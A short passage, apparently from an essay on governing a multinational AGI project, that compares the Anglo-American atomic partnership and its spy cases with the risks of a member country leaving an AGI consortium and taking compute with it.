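The partnership also shows how extra members can weaken security. The spy Klaus Fuchs was one of the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos. Another British physicist, Alan Nunn May, worked on the joint effort in Montreal. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the new law, the authorities arrested him for spying. His arrest was part of the reason the law was so strict.

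A country that left an AGI project would have less time to use what it knew. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a former member that learned nothing new would need twice as much compute as the project after eight months and four times as much after 16. But it might not have to wait for chips as Britain did for plutonium, because it could already have them. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's chips would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the remaining members would have to shut down a departing country's data centres before its government took control of them.
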